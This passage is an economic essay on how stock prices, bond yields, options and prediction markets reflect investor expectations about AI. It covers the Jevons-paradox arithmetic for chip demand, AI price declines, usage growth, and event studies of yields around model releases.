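- On 8 October a chip fund fell 3.4% after OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue was $50 billion, when the press had reported $70 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Chip, Cloud Stocks Edge Up Overnight* explains that the higher figure included partners' sales.
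- On 22 October the index fell 6.7%, a day after Meta announced that it would issue new shares to help pay for AI. The Standard's *Steep bill for AI buildout punishes Meta, other tech favorites* also mentions poor results at the equipment maker Lam Research.
- On 4 December Nvidia was down nearly 8% by late morning. NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* blames stalled revenue at OpenAI, and links to another story about testimony by Nvidia's chief executive and a possible delay to a company filing.

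### Whether efficiency lowers or raises hardware demand

Analysts disagree about whether efficiency news should push chip shares down at all. Efficiency cuts the hardware needed for each task, but it also makes tasks cheaper, and people may then use AI so much more that total demand rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. The arithmetic is

hardware demand = number of tasks × hardware per task

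If the hardware needed per task halves, demand for hardware rises only if usage more than doubles. How much usage grows depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly usage responds to price. If price and hardware per task both fall by a factor of k, and usage rises by a factor of k^ε, hardware demand changes by a factor of k^(ε − 1).

| Elasticity | Usage after cost and price halve | Hardware demand |
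|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41x | 0.71x |
| 1 | 2.00x | 1.00x |
| 1.5 | 2.83x | 1.41x |

The table assumes that the seller passes on the whole saving. If cost halves but the seller cuts the price by only a quarter, then with an elasticity of 1.5 usage rises 1.54-fold and hardware demand falls by 23%. ChatGPT's guests are an extreme case. They already paid nothing, so the saving can't lower their price, and OpenAI needs fewer chips for them unless it gives them more to do.

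Two other considerations favour the optimists. First, when chips are scarce, the computing capacity that efficiency frees up initially goes to customers who were waiting. Moonshot AI had to stop accepting new subscribers soon after releasing Kimi K3 because it could not serve them all. The Decoder makes a similar point about OpenAI, arguing that data centres take so long to build that efficiency mostly gives laboratories breathing room. Second, a laboratory competing to build the best model usually uses freed capacity for a larger training run.

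In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimate that AI prices are falling 13x a year. At that rate, prices halve every 3.2 months, and total spending rises only if usage grows more than 13-fold a year.

Prices can fall without efficiency rising, however. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* points out that competition can also lower prices, and that this part of the decline stops once sellers have no excess margin left to cut. *The Price of Progress* estimates a fall of about threefold a year after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, which is a better guide to the technical part. The rate also depends on the task. The same paper cites work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on a harder one.

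Most buyers also don't get the full price decline, because they move to better models. OpenAI's o1-preview cost $60 per million output tokens in January 2025. Eighteen months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $50. Spending has held up partly because the price of the best model hardly changed, even as the price of a given capability fell sharply.

Usage has grown very quickly by the one public measure Taboga reports. Traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 7.49 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in July 2026. It grew 14-fold in the first year, slightly above the 13-fold threshold, and almost another eightfold in the next six months. But OpenRouter was gaining customers throughout, so its traffic overstates the growth of the whole market. On the other hand, token counts understate growth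 in useful work, because a token from a 2026 model often does more than one from a 2025 model.

Hardware spending has risen as well, as Nvidia's revenue shows. In October, Meta raised the bottom of its 2026 spending forecast from $130 billion to $135 billion and kept the top at $145 billion, The Standard reports. It also spent $2.12 billion more cash than it brought in during the third quarter, its first such shortfall in more than a decade. Such spending reflects what Meta expects from AI, and it can exceed demand.

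Taboga calls the record since DeepSeek "Jevons paradox in practice". The data are consistent with that but can't prove it, because nobody knows how many chips companies would have bought if efficiency had not improved. Agents and reasoning models, which use far more tokens per task, would have raised demand anyway. The record does rule out the simple prediction that a large fall in cost must soon shrink chip sales. Revenue may be a harder test. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target. If prices keep falling and revenue stalls across the industry, usage is no longer growing fast enough to make up for the lower prices.

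### Bond yields, options and prediction markets

Investors' expectations about AI itself might be easier to see in interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead, so both beliefs should push long-term rates up. In a standard model,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of catastrophe

where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1%, γ of 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If investors became sure that growth would rise to 10%, the rate would go to 11%. A one-in-ten chance of such growth adds less than one percentage point, which is easy to miss among movements caused by inflation and central banks.

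*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used this reasoning to argue that investors did not expect transformative AI soon, because interest rates and the prices of AI-related assets were too low. Chip shares soared in 2026, but the ten-year American government bond yielded about 4.5% that July, little more than in 2023 and 2024. So investors seem to expect AI to make some companies very profitable without transforming the whole economy. They could be wrong, or unable to bet on the outcomes that matter most.

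Andrews and Farboodi also ran an event study on bonds and found that long-term yields fell around model releases in 2023 and 2024, by a cumulative 1.5 percentage points. The theory predicts that yields rise if better models make explosive growth or catastrophe more likely. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the study with 47 releases, adding many open-weight models. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same around the typical open one, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

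His windows run from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. The 47 windows of 31 days total 1,457 days, but the period has only about 700 trading days, so an average day falls inside about two windows. He handles the overlap with a regression that estimates a separate effect for each day of the window, adds the effects where windows overlap, and subtracts the general trend in yields. This is the right approach, but it can't do much to remove the effect of a Federal Reserve decision or a jobs report that falls in the same six weeks.

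For a forecaster, Björkegren's most important finding is that the response of yields did not vary meaningfully with how good a model was, how close it was to the frontier, or whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their dates for general AI. If yields were tracking expected progress, a major advance should move them more than a minor one. Higher rates would be ambiguous in any case. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) shows in a theoretical model that rates could rise because people compete to own a share of future AI labour, in addition to any effect from expected growth.

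Options have received much less study as evidence about AI. Their prices mostly reflect how far investors expect a share to move. If a pair of one-month options that pays out on a move in either direction costs $15 on a $150 share, investors are paying for a move of roughly 10%, and the price is the same whether they fear a new algorithm or a bad earnings report. Prediction markets can at least offer contracts on AI events, and they help to date news. One market on the release of GPT-5 began to move around 3 August 2025, a few days before the launch, which suggests that some traders knew or guessed it was coming. But a contract on a release date pays the same whether the model is a breakthrough or a disappointment. Taboga also reports that futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, and warns that thin trading may limit how informative they are.

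None of these prices isolates the effect of software progress from that of bigger data centres, better data or higher sales. They also barely reflect some possible outcomes. Investors have little reason to bet on a catastrophe that would leave them unable to spend their winnings, and those who expect a government to seize or tax the profits from AI won't pay much for shares even if progress is rapid.
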